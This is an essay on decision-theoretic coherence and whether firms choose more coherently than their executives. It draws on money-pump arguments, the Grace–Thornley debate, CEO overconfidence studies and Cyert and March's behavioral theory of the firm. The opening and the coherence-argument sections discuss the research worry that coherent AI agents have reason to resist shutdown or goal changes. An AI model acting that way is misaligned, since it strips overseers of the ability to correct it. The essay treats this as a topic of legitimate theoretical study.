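# Whether firms decide more coherently than the people who run them

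## What coherence means for a person and for a firm

Decision theory studies how someone with given preferences and beliefs ought to choose. Its main requirement is coherence: choices should fit one stable set of preferences and beliefs, so that the chooser never takes a combination of options that is worse, by the chooser's own standards, than another available one. People often violate this requirement, usually without serious consequences. A firm consists of people, but it also has budgets, accounts, approval committees and auditors, which can catch contradictions that individuals let through. A firm might therefore decide more coherently than the people who run it. It might also decide less coherently, because it contains many people with different ideas of what the firm is for.

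The question also matters to AI safety researchers, some of whom argue that capable agents come under coherence pressure, meaning any process (losses, learning, training, selection) that makes incoherent choosers more coherent or removes them. An agent that coherently pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off or having its goal changed. On this view, coherence pressure works against corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it.

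Humans are the most capable animals and have evolved for a very long time, yet they are still incoherent. This fits badly with the idea that selection pressure makes capable agents coherent. Perhaps the pressure is weak. Or perhaps it instead acted on organizations, whose procedures correct enough individual error that individuals never had to improve.

### The rules of coherent choice

Theorists define coherence by a short list of rules, or axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.

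Independence is harder to see. It requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and some third thing Z otherwise to a gamble that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. Z is equally likely in both gambles, so it should not affect the choice. The best-known violation comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But many of the same people choose a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. This violates independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options.

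The fourth axiom, continuity, is a technical one. It is roughly the assumption that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed. The mathematicians showed that anyone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if they had given every outcome o a number u(o), called its utility, and then picked the option X with the highest expected utility, EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability that X leads to o.

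Two more rules concern beliefs and time. The probabilities a person gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent. A manager who gives a new product a 60 percent chance of succeeding and a 60 percent chance of failing would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it succeeds and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. The manager would then have paid $1.20 for a certain $1. Consistency over time requires that a plan still look best when the day comes, unless the planner has learned something new. Someone who in January prefers $110 on March 31 to $100 on March 30, but takes the $100 when March 30 comes, breaks this rule.

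### A money pump

The standard argument for these rules is the money pump, a series of trades that the chooser accepts one by one but that together leave it with less than it started with. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what she has for anything she prefers. She starts with A. A trader swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $1 each time. She now has A again but is $3 poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops her from making the same trades again.

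Such preferences can come from sensible habits. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. To the academic, a $500 difference in pay doesn't outweigh one step in rank, but a $1,000 difference outweighs two. Each comparison looks reasonable, but the academic ends up preferring full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

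In the simple version, nobody who saw this coming would fall for it. Suppose only the last of the three swaps carries a fee, of one dollar, and she knows the whole schedule. She works backward. Once she held B, she would pay the dollar to trade it for A, so taking B would leave her with A minus a dollar. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C and loses nothing.

But Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that she loses money because she looks ahead. The trader first offers to take a dollar and let her keep A for good. If she declines, he will offer B for A, and if she declines that too, C for A. She reasons that she would take C at the last offer, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Declining the first offer therefore means ending with B, and she prefers A minus a dollar to B. So she pays a dollar to keep A, which she already owns and could have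 kept for free by declining all three offers.

Someone with incoherent preferences can do badly even if nobody swindles them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives an example without trade. Its agent moves through a series of states, knows exactly where each action leads, and cares only about the state it ends in. Suppose it can reach every state from every other, but always stays where it is. It then ends in X if it starts in X and in Y if it starts in Y, though it could have reached either state from both. Staying put can be the best policy only if the agent values X and Y equally, and the same is true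 of every other pair of states. If it prefers any state to another, it is choosing badly from at least one starting state.

The proof assumes that there is no uncertainty and that the agent values only final states. The second assumption is necessary because, if the agent could also value the steps along the way, some set of values would always make the steps it took the best ones.

### Accuracy, profit and regularity

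Coherence is easy to confuse with other virtues, such as accuracy. Suppose an oil company expects $120 a barrel for the next decade and every division plans on that figure, but the price settles at $60. The company's decisions are coherent because they all fit together, but it loses a fortune because the forecast was inaccurate.

Profit is also a poor sign of coherence. A company that owns the only bridge across a wide river can stay profitable on tolls for years even if its departments contradict one another. A family firm that turns down lucrative growth to keep control may be entirely coherent, because the family wants control as well as profit.

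Confusing coherence with regularity matters most for firms, because procedures most obviously produce regularity. Following the same rule every time makes behaviour predictable, but not necessarily coherent. Suppose a purchasing manual tells clerks to buy from the more reliable supplier unless the other is more than $10 cheaper. Supplier A is the most reliable and charges $100, B comes next at $92, and C is the least reliable at $84. The rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every clerk can follow the manual exactly, and any outsider can predict the orders. But if the offers arrive two at a time, the firm will keep switching from C to B to A and back to C, paying for each switch. This is the same problem the professor had, but here it comes from a written policy.

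### What it takes for a firm to be coherent

A firm has no mind, so "the firm prefers" is shorthand for what its people decide in its name. Those decisions are coherent only if the firm makes the same trade-off across divisions, over time, and regardless of which employee handles the case.

Take divisions first. One plant spends $200 for every hour of downtime it avoids, while another refuses to spend $50. Move $200 from the first plant to the second and the firm loses one hour and gains four, for the same money. So the firm was holding a combination that was worse by its own standards, though neither plant manager did anything foolish. (If an hour is worth four times as much in the first plant, the two prices are fine. Different treatment is incoherent only where the cases are alike in what the firm cares about.)

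A firm is incoherent over time if its board approves a warehouse in March, pays a penalty to cancel it in June and revives it in September without learning anything new. It is incoherent across employees if, for example, two underwriters at one insurer quote $9,000 and $14,000 for the same risk. Brokers soon notice, so the insurer sells the policies it has priced too low and loses business when it has priced too high.

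This assumes that the firm has its own standard for judging one combination of decisions worse than another. Owners want returns, the sales director wants volume, and the plant manager wants a quiet year. The standard could be the owners' goals or the strategy the board has approved, and a firm may look coherent by one and incoherent by the other. Anyone who claims that a firm is more coherent than its managers therefore has to say which standard they are using.

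Anyone who claims that firms decide more coherently than people also has to specify the comparison, because the claim can mean two things. One comparison is between a firm and its own managers on the same decision. The claim is then that the plant manager, the finance director and the chief executive, each deciding alone, would contradict themselves more often than the firm does once the proposal has passed through its budget and its board. The other comparison is between groups and individuals in general, where the group might be strangers in a laboratory who discuss a gamble for ten minutes and then choose together. Such a group has no accounts, no precedents and nobody whose job is to check its decisions, so it might do no better than its members even if a real firm does much better. It might also do better than its members when a firm would not, because people in a firm have careers and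 divisions to protect. Laboratory evidence is therefore only indirect evidence about firms.

### Grace's force for coherence

Even if incoherence leaves people and firms worse off, they won't necessarily become more coherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) gives the most useful account of what does follow. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and so, the argument goes, coherence rules out no behaviour and can't predict any. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching is coherent if it wants that exact sequence of twitches. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped her.

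Grace replies that coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible. She also replies that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on how an observer might reinterpret its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants the mountains and the other wants the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a reason to change something, and it probably will eventually. She also mentions a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently, so that it expands into textiles one week and cuts back to its core business the next. This wastes effort even if none of the executives sabotages the others.

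Grace describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change an agent. The agent may reform itself, whoever builds or selects it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. For firms, the third depends on how markets select among them. None of the three is guaranteed to work, and she concedes that humans have not been "whipped into coherence" in hundreds of thousands of years.

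A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), explains when self-reform should happen. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth the trouble, and the agent must both take the loss as a reason to change and be able to change its own preferences. Where these conditions fail, the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

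The list was written for minds, but it fits firms rather well and suggests why they might differ from people. A person can hardly list her preferences, let alone check them for circles. A firm keeps records, so an accountant can compare the two plants' spending. The sums are also larger, and a firm can rewrite a purchasing rule in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a taste for sugar. Firms fit the list least well on motive, because the loss falls on the firm, while the manager who would have to give up the $200 may be happy with the arrangement.

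In the comments under Grace's post, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has said what the "preferences" inside a real agent are. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. Health points are related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points wouldn't know what to do. Shah also objected that the argument may show how an agent that cares about something comes to pursue it more consistently, but can't show that an intelligent system must care about anything. Grace accepted the distinction and restated her claim as being about how agents go from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah agreed with that version, but neither of them settled how strong the force is.

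Shah's reservation matters little for firms, because a firm has at least weak goals from its founding. Ngo's reservation is harder to answer. An investigator can check a firm's decisions against its written targets, which a brain doesn't have, but the firm's people may be acting on different ones.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection to the argument. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation if it cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Writers on AI often cite the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern for this claim, but that theorem assumes the axioms, derives the utility function, and does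 not address losses. Others cite results that concern only beliefs, or that assume completeness from the start.

Thornley thinks the argument fails on completeness. Suppose a manager cannot rank a factory in Ohio against a brand in Brazil. If she were indifferent between them, adding $1,000 to the factory option would make her prefer it. If she is still just as unable to choose, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

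A gap can expose her to a money pump. She may swap the factory for the brand, since she doesn't prefer the factory, and then swap the brand for the same factory minus $10,000, since she doesn't prefer the brand to that either. These two trades leave her $10,000 worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up the factory at full value, so she refuses the factory minus $10,000 and keeps the brand. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never makes her act against a preference, and it protects her from any money pump that relies on her gaps.

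Gustafsson, who offers a money pump against incomplete preferences, holds that options that are no longer available don't affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley replies that the argument about AI is a prediction about behavior, and that an agent that keeps track of what it turned down will not lose the money, whether or not it is rational.

Other replies criticized Thornley's framing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said the definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. He would count any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property, and many such proofs exist. He also doubted that the writers Thornley criticizes believed such a strong claim. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter, because the claim about dominated strategies is still unproved. He does accept that if an agent has complete preferences and avoids dominated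 strategies, it must be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell, writing later against critics of coherence arguments in general, insist that whatever preferences an agent has internally, its choices also reveal preferences, and that coherence concerns the revealed ones. This doesn't quite answer Thornley's case, because his policy relies on memory and the agent in their theorem has none apart from the current state of the world.

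Thornley seems to be right about completeness, and the point also applies to firms. A firm that has never settled how much profit to give up for safety has incomplete preferences, but it isn't incoherent in the sense used here as long as it doesn't end up with a combination it ranks below one it has already refused. A person can remember what she has refused, but a firm can follow Thornley's policy only if someone records what the board turned down and the next manager reads the record. Incomplete preferences also matter for corrigibility, because an AI system that can avoid losses without a complete ranking may not need a settled preference about staying switched on.

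### Asking people to rank coherence

One early attempt to compare organizations with people and machines relied on opinions. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, recruited 14 acquaintances who all had or were working toward doctorates. Four of them drew up lists totaling 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as corporations, governments and charities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis that smarter things behave less coherently.

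The rankings supported Sohl-Dickstein's expectation. Among living creatures, machine-learning models and organizations alike, the ones that raters ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence. Raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what he had measured. He presented the exercise as a pilot.

He also raised the opposite possibility for firms, that companies are smarter or more coherent than people, which the raters' placement of organizations relative to individuals left open. He suggested that structured internal rules might let an organization direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them could manage alone. He was wary of relying on comparisons across categories. At least one rater had ranked every organization above every individual on intelligence, for lack of a better way to compare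 them.

Rankings like these can't settle the question. Raters were given several descriptions of coherence at once (fitting a single utility function, having self-consistent goals, not being a "hot mess") and may have picked different ones. People tend to see muddle in plans they can't follow, and large organizations have plans that few outsiders can follow. The survey also compared institutions with one another and with famous individuals, but not with their own managers. For later work, Sohl-Dickstein proposed a more objective measure, the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to things unconnected with its mission. That would catch some waste, but it would miss the two plants that pay different prices for the same hour, since both are working on the mission. By 2026 researchers were measuring incoherence in AI models directly. The equivalent for a firm would be to have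 its managers make a set of decisions separately, put the same set through the firm's full procedure, and count the contradictions each time.

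## How managers' biases reach the firm's decisions

The simplest reason to expect coherent firms is that organizations might filter out their leaders' errors. Finance researchers long assumed something like this. *Are CEOs Less Influenced by Biases?* (2021), a Wharton Magazine summary of a review by the economists Marius Guenzel and Ulrike Malmendier, gives the usual reasons: top managers are clever and well educated, they adjust after mistakes, and boards and markets keep them in check. If that were right, a chief executive's bias (error in the same direction across cases) would have little effect on what the firm does.

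It is hard to test whether a chief executive's biases affect a firm's decisions, because those decisions are often the only record of what the chief executive believes. If a company overpays for a rival, the chief executive may have been overconfident or unlucky, or may have wanted to run a bigger company. Researchers need evidence of bias from a source other than the decision they are trying to explain.

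### Overconfidence and stock options

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for signs of overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own money. Large firms pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day the firm granted the option. An option typically lasts ten years, and the holder can exercise it (buy the share at that price) after about four or five.

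An ordinary investor with a stock option does best to wait before exercising it, because the share may rise further and he can spread his risk by owning other things. Chief executives can't spread their risk this way, since they may not sell their options or bet against their company's shares, and their pay, reputation and next job also depend on the company. So once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious chief executive should exercise the option, sell the share and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate infer that those who keep holding their options overestimate how well the company will do under their leadership.

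To set a threshold for when an executive should exercise options, they used an existing model of option exercise and assumed a fairly cautious executive with about two thirds of his wealth in company stock. This implies that an executive who can buy at $100 should have exercised at least some of his options by the fifth year if the share has reached $167. They then applied three rules to the chief executives of 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. The first counts people as overconfident if they held on past that threshold at least twice, as 58 of the 113 who had the chance did. The second counts anyone who ever held an option into its last year (85 of 661). These people had usually passed up a lot of money, since the median share was worth about $353 for every $100 it would have cost to buy. The third counts those who, in their first five years in the data, were net buyers of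 company stock in more years than they were net sellers (97 of 158).

The rules correlate weakly, at 0.25 for the two option rules and only 0.06 for the $167 rule and the stock-buying rule. Malmendier and Tate think the rules capture the same trait, but a correlation of 0.06 is weak evidence for that. Their later review, *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), compares two databases that should have identified the same late exercisers and finds a correlation of 0.56. It classes around 40 percent of chief executives as overconfident in the newer data, about twice the share in the older data, perhaps only because firms had begun to grant many more options. The review also describes a measure by Otto that doesn't use options. Otto counted how often a firm's voluntary earnings forecasts turned out too high, and this measure correlated with late exercise.

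So the label "overconfident" is unreliable for any one person. But random labelling mistakes usually make differences between two groups harder to detect, and Malmendier and Tate still found some.

### Investment that follows the cash

In their model, an overconfident chief executive invests too much. Suppose an investment of I dollars returns R(I), each extra dollar returns less than the one before, and the interest rate is zero. A chief executive who judges returns correctly invests until the last dollar returns one dollar, where R′(I) = 1. One who overestimates returns by a fraction Δ expects (1 + Δ) × R(I) and invests until R′(I) = 1/(1 + Δ). If he overestimates by 25 percent, the last dollar he invests returns only 80 cents.

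That happens if the firm has enough cash or can borrow safely. Otherwise he has to sell new shares, and investors will pay only what they think the shares are worth. He thinks they are worth more, so he cuts back the investment. His spending therefore rises and falls with the firm's cash, while in this model the better-calibrated chief executive's spending doesn't depend on cash.

The data fit this. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment at firms whose chief executives had let the $167 threshold pass than at comparable firms. Malmendier and Tate then sorted firms by how much they depended on selling shares. In the most dependent fifth, the difference between firms whose chief executives held options into the last year and the rest was about 50 cents. There was no significant difference in the other four fifths. Some of the results lose statistical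 significance once the calculation allows for correlation between observations of the same firm in different years. Economists also disagree about whether a link between cash flow and investment is a sign of distortion.

A firm can be coherent even if it approves a project in a year when it has cash and turns down the same project in a year when it doesn't. If the chief executive believes that investors undervalue the shares, then by his own standards money from new shares costs more than the firm's own cash. In the model, he maximizes expected value correctly but uses the wrong number for R. He even bets his own savings on the same belief. His firm is coherent but inaccurate, like the oil company with the wrong price forecast.

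The usual remedy for a self-serving manager is to pay him in shares, so that he gains when the owners gain. But an overconfident manager already thinks he is acting in the owners' interest, so more shares won't change his mind. Malmendier and Tate instead suggest more active boards and limits on the use of internal funds.

### Acquisitions

Buying another company is a larger and usually more personal decision. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used 394 of the same firms and counted deals worth at least 5 percent of the buyer's value. They classed a chief executive as a late exerciser if he or she held an option into its last year when the share price was at least 40 percent above the exercise price.

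Late exercisers made at least one such acquisition in 108 of 662 years, or 16 percent. Other chief executives did so in 343 of 3,249 years, or 11 percent. The odds of an acquisition were therefore 1.65 times as high for late exercisers. Some of this difference could reflect the kind of firm that employs them, so Malmendier and Tate also compared chief executives within the same firm. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option to the end and made no acquisitions in his four years in the data, while his successor, Reuben Mark, held options to the end and made four acquisitions in eleven years. The difference between late exercisers and others remained when Malmendier and Tate used only these within-firm comparisons.

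Investors also liked the late exercisers' deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90 percent relative to the market when a late exerciser was in charge and 0.12 percent otherwise. The gap grew to more than a full percentage point once Malmendier and Tate controlled for how the buyer paid, whether the two companies were in the same industry, and similar differences. They estimate that the 11 percent of chief executives they classed as overconfident accounted for 44 percent of the value that buyers' shareholders lost around bids. A three-day price change reflects only investors' first guess about a deal, but there is no obvious reason for investors to be more pessimistic about late exercisers' deals unless those deals are worse.

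The evidence for some of the more specific predictions was weaker. As predicted, late exercisers were especially likely to buy companies in unrelated industries, and to buy when their own firm had plenty of cash. But the differences between these cases and the others were mostly too small to rule out chance.

### Other reasons to hold an option

All of this assumes that late exercise is a sign of overconfidence, but someone might hold an option too long for several other reasons. A chief executive might know something good about the company that investors don't, in which case he should make money by waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared late exercisers' actual returns with what they would have earned by exercising in the fifth year and investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The late exercisers came out ahead only 46 percent of the time, and on average they gained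 nothing.

They also separated late exercisers who lost money by waiting from those who always profited. The link between cash and investment was as strong among the losers as in the whole group. The losers were also more clearly inclined to make acquisitions, though the difference between losers and winners could be due to chance. Losing money doesn't prove that a belief was unfounded, since someone with good information can still be unlucky, so the average returns are better evidence.

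Risk tolerance would explain only part of the evidence. A manager who doesn't mind risk might hold his options, but he should also be willing to borrow, which would make his investment depend less on cash. Risk tolerance also wouldn't explain why late exercisers preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash, or why investors reacted poorly to their bids.

The signalling explanation is that chief executives hold options to show investors that they believe in the company. If this worked, investors would trust them more, pay a fair price for new shares and welcome their acquisitions, but Malmendier and Tate found the reverse. They admit they have no direct evidence against the possibility that a board pushes its chief executive to send the signal even though it doesn't work.

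Putting off taxes could explain why managers hold their options, but not why they buy companies. Procrastination doesn't fit either, because more than two thirds of the managers who held options until the final year before they expired had made other trades in their own portfolios in the previous two years. An empire builder, who wants a bigger company at the owners' expense, would know that his deals were bad and would sell his own stake early.

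As a further check, they counted business press articles that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" and articles that called him "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". This measure correlated with late exercise and gave the same main results. Journalists may call someone confident because he is buying companies, although the two sets of articles covered similar kinds of events.

Malmendier and Tate concede in a footnote that these chief executives might just be bad at their jobs, but reply that the mistakes all run toward overestimating future returns, which "overconfident" describes better than "unskilled". That seems right as a description of the pattern, but the distinction hardly matters here, because in either case the chief executives' errors reached the firm's decisions.

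### Finance chiefs and the range of their forecasts

Researchers can also ask executives directly what they expect. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), used a quarterly Duke University survey of finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. The survey asks them what return they expect on the S&P 500 over the next year. It also asks for a low figure, which they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they judge the uncertainty correctly, the actual return should land between the two figures 80 percent of the time.

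Across more than 13,300 forecasts between 2001 and 2011, the actual market return fell within the forecast range 36.3 percent of the time. Turbulent markets explain only part of this low rate, because the figure was 59 percent even in the calmest quarters. The average forecast range was 14.5 percentage points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the corresponding range of historical returns.

Usually only 5 to 8 percent of those who receive the survey answer it, and they may be unusually sure of themselves. A finance chief also loses nothing by answering carelessly. But the executives also gave ranges that were too narrow when forecasting returns on their own firms' projects, and those who did worst at forecasting the stock market tended to do worst at forecasting these returns.

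The average forecast, by contrast, was accurate. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data and found that finance chiefs expected an average return of about 5.0 percent and the market delivered about the same. Their bias was in judging how far off their forecasts might be. This bias also got worse. From late 2011, the actual return fell within their range only 24 percent of the time.

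Boutros and colleagues tested whether feedback corrects this miscalibration by following finance chiefs who answered repeatedly. After a miss, when the outcome fell outside their range, the finance chiefs widened their next range by about 2 points, from a starting width of about 12. They would have needed to add nearly 30 points to match the historical record. They widened the range by 3 points after their first miss and not at all by their ninth. The quarter with the worst initial calibration widened their ranges by only 3 percent after a miss, compared with 24 percent for the quarter with the best.

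This is evidence against the idea that executives learn to overcome their bias, but it isn't evidence of incoherence. Boutros and colleagues show that the pattern broadly matches Bayesian learning, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, if executives start out too sure of how calm the market is. Executives would then revise their beliefs in the right direction, but by less each time as they become more certain. Boutros and colleagues also cite a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the probabilities firms give for future employment and costs are generally consistent with one another.

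The narrow ranges may affect what firms do, but this is less certain. Ben-David and colleagues found that firms whose finance chiefs were more miscalibrated invested more and carried more debt, and that investment rose in the years after a miscalibrated finance chief arrived. They don't claim that the finance chief caused the rise. A firm that already plans to expand may look for a bold finance chief.

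### Executives who change firms

The same problem affects broader research on whether executives carry their policies with them. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar examined executives who moved between firms. For example, a company that has always borrowed little might start to borrow heavily after hiring someone who did so at her last firm. A manager fixed effect is the part of a firm's policy that goes with the person, after allowing for the firm and the year. Ben-David and colleagues describe the effect that Bertrand and Schoar found as pronounced, but note that Bertrand and Schoar didn't study what about the executives produced it.

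If these effects are real, they are a sign of incoherence. A firm whose debt policy depends on who holds the job is like Grace's company with its rotating chief executives. It trades off risk and return differently when the manager changes, even if its business stays the same.

The main criticism of studies that follow executives from job to job is that firms don't hire at random. A board that has decided to borrow more will look for an executive who has done it before, and the change in policy then comes from the board. In that case the firm may be perfectly coherent, because it chose the policy before it hired the executive. Following executives between jobs can't show whether the board or the executive caused the change, since the new policy arrives with the new executive either way.

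A similar criticism applies to Malmendier and Tate, because a board might choose a chief executive for his overconfidence. They answer that such a board should know the drawbacks and guard against them, so distorted investment would still be a failure of the firm. That is a fair reply about bad investments, but it doesn't answer the criticism about fixed effects, which may involve no mistake.

### A price that changed after the deal

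One way around the hiring problem is to study variation that nobody chose. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) does this for sunk costs, money that a firm has already spent and can't get back. A coherent firm that cares about future returns ignores sunk costs when it decides whether to keep a business, and compares what the business will earn with what a buyer would pay for it.

Comparing expensive acquisitions with cheap ones wouldn't show whether firms do this, because firms pay more for better businesses and have good reason to keep those. Guenzel instead studied deals in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. The stock market moves between the binding agreement and the completion of the deal.

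Suppose a firm agrees to buy a business for 10 million of its own shares when they trade at $50, which makes the cost $500 million. The cost becomes $550 million if the market lifts the shares to $55 before completion, or $450 million if it takes them down to $45. The firm hands over the same 10 million shares for the same business either way. A rise in the buyer's own share price might mean that investors had learned something good about the deal, so Guenzel used movements in the overall market, which carry much less information about any particular acquisition.

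Firms were less likely to sell businesses they had acquired if those businesses had happened to cost them more. They later sold acquired businesses at an 8 to 9 percent lower rate when the accidental change in cost was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th. The effect is modest, and most decisions to sell would have been the same without it. Guenzel thinks the evidence fits an "intrapersonal" explanation, in which the cost affects the person who incurred it.

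A firm can forecast the prospects of two equally promising businesses correctly and still treat them differently because the market rose before one deal closed and fell before the other. This is the clearest incoherence in the research on managers' biases, since an overconfident buyer acts sensibly on a false belief. The owners have no reason to want the difference, but the chief executive may, if selling means admitting that a purchase failed and the admission is more embarrassing when the recorded price was higher. In that case the chief executive's choices would be coherent even though the firm's were not.

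### What the same manager would do alone

These findings mostly concern large, infrequent decisions by a few people at the top. Even chief executives who exercised their stock options late made a sizable acquisition in only about one year in six. They get little practice at such decisions, and deals differ enough that a bad result is easy to blame on circumstances. Firms make thousands of similar decisions about prices, orders and routine repairs, where contradictions are easier to spot, and they may well do better there.

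Even for the large decisions, researchers have mainly compared firms with other firms. These comparisons can show that organizations don't completely remove their leaders' errors, but not how much of the error they remove. Suppose an overconfident chief executive would buy five companies in a decade if left alone, but his board talks him out of three. A more cautious chief executive buys one. A researcher sees two acquisitions against one and correctly concludes that overconfidence matters, but has no record of the three acquisitions the board prevented.

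A few studies compare managers' private choices with their firms' choices. Malmendier and Tate did so with stock options, and Ben-David and colleagues cite work by Cronqvist, Makhija and Yonker that found a relation between how much chief executives borrow personally and how much their firms borrow. This correlation is evidence that something personal affects the firm's decisions, but because a mortgage and a corporate bond are different decisions, we can't tell from it whether the firm weakened that influence.

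Organizations might even add to the error. Ben-David and colleagues describe an argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks, so they tend either to reach the top or to get fired, while other managers end up in the middle ranks. A firm that promotes people on their results would then give its biggest decisions to someone more overconfident than most of its staff.

Sunk costs may be another case. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) describes an experiment in which individuals made investment decisions for real money. The more they had put in at the start, the less likely they were to continue, which is the opposite of the usual error. The usual error appeared only in hypothetical scenarios, whereas the firms in Guenzel's data made it with real money. Organizations may contribute to the error, because managers routinely have to explain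 losses to others, such as a failed acquisition to a board, and people in an experiment don't. But the stakes and the people were too different to conclude that organizations cause it.

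## How firms work with conflicting goals

Even managers without biases would disagree about what their firm should do. A sales director and a plant manager may forecast demand equally well and still want different amounts of stock, because the company judges them on different results. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, explains how firms keep working despite such disagreements. Cyert and March wrote it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where a group of researchers wanted to understand how people in organizations actually make decisions (Augier, *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*).

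### A coalition without a shared goal

Cyert and March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who take part because each gets something out of it, whereas economists usually treated it as one person maximizing profit. March thought executives couldn't end the members' disagreements by naming profit as the common goal and paying everyone enough to pursue it, and that they spend much of their time as political brokers.

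In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, the economist Robert Gibbons (2019), a former student of March's, describes how members of the coalition compensate one another with authority, personal treatment and policy as well as money. For example, a business school dean who needs the support of a majority of the faculty might promise to favor strategy over finance. The promise wins support, but it also changes what the school does from then on. Bargaining over who gets what therefore also sets the organization's goals.

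Goals that arise this way may conflict. A firm may promise its sales director two-day delivery one year and promise its bank to hold less stock the next, and perhaps nobody compares the promises until an order goes out late. Cyert and March wrote that individuals have goals but "collectivities of people do not". If they are right, the firm has no single standard of its own, only targets left over from separate deals. An investigator can still check whether other decisions would have met those targets better, taken together.

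### Quasi-resolution of conflict

Cyert and March used the term "quasi-resolution of conflict" for the ways a firm keeps working while its members' goals stay in conflict. One way is local rationality, where each department solves its own part of the problem by its own standards. Sales staff think about customers, plant staff think about machines, and neither group has to weigh the two concerns against each other.

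Firms also use acceptable-level rules, which set a target for each goal instead of requiring the best result. For example, the sales department may want at least 95 percent of orders to go out on time, while the finance department wants stock to stay below $400,000. Many production plans may satisfy both. If each department insisted on its own best result, no plan would satisfy both, because more stock always makes late orders less likely.

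When targets still conflict, the firm deals with them one at a time, a practice called sequential attention. Managers work on whichever goal is falling short until it reaches an acceptable level, then move on to the next, so nobody has to decide how much extra inventory is worth holding to avoid a late order.

Separating departments can calm a conflict without settling it. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on organizational conflict, describes a study of Motorola by Joseph and Wilson. The corporate office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, while one of the older units saw it as a threat. The two units fought over the same money and customers until the company separated them, which let each concentrate on its own technology and turned a destructive quarrel into competition. But the company no longer had to choose between the technologies, so it could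 keep funding both even if that wasn't the best use of its money.

### Three departments and a warehouse

A hypothetical company sells 1,000 desk fans a week all year. It loses too many orders when its stock falls to 2,000 fans, which upsets the sales department. The finance department objects when stock reaches 4,000, because the company could use the money elsewhere. The plant manager wants to make the same number of fans every week.

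In January the company has 2,000 fans in stock and customers are complaining. It takes up the sales department's problem and raises output to 1,200 a week. The complaints soon stop, but nobody has a reason to lower output, so stock grows by 200 a week and reaches 4,000 after ten weeks. The finance department's problem is now the urgent one, so the company cuts output to 800 a week. Ten weeks later stock is back to 2,000 and customers are complaining again.

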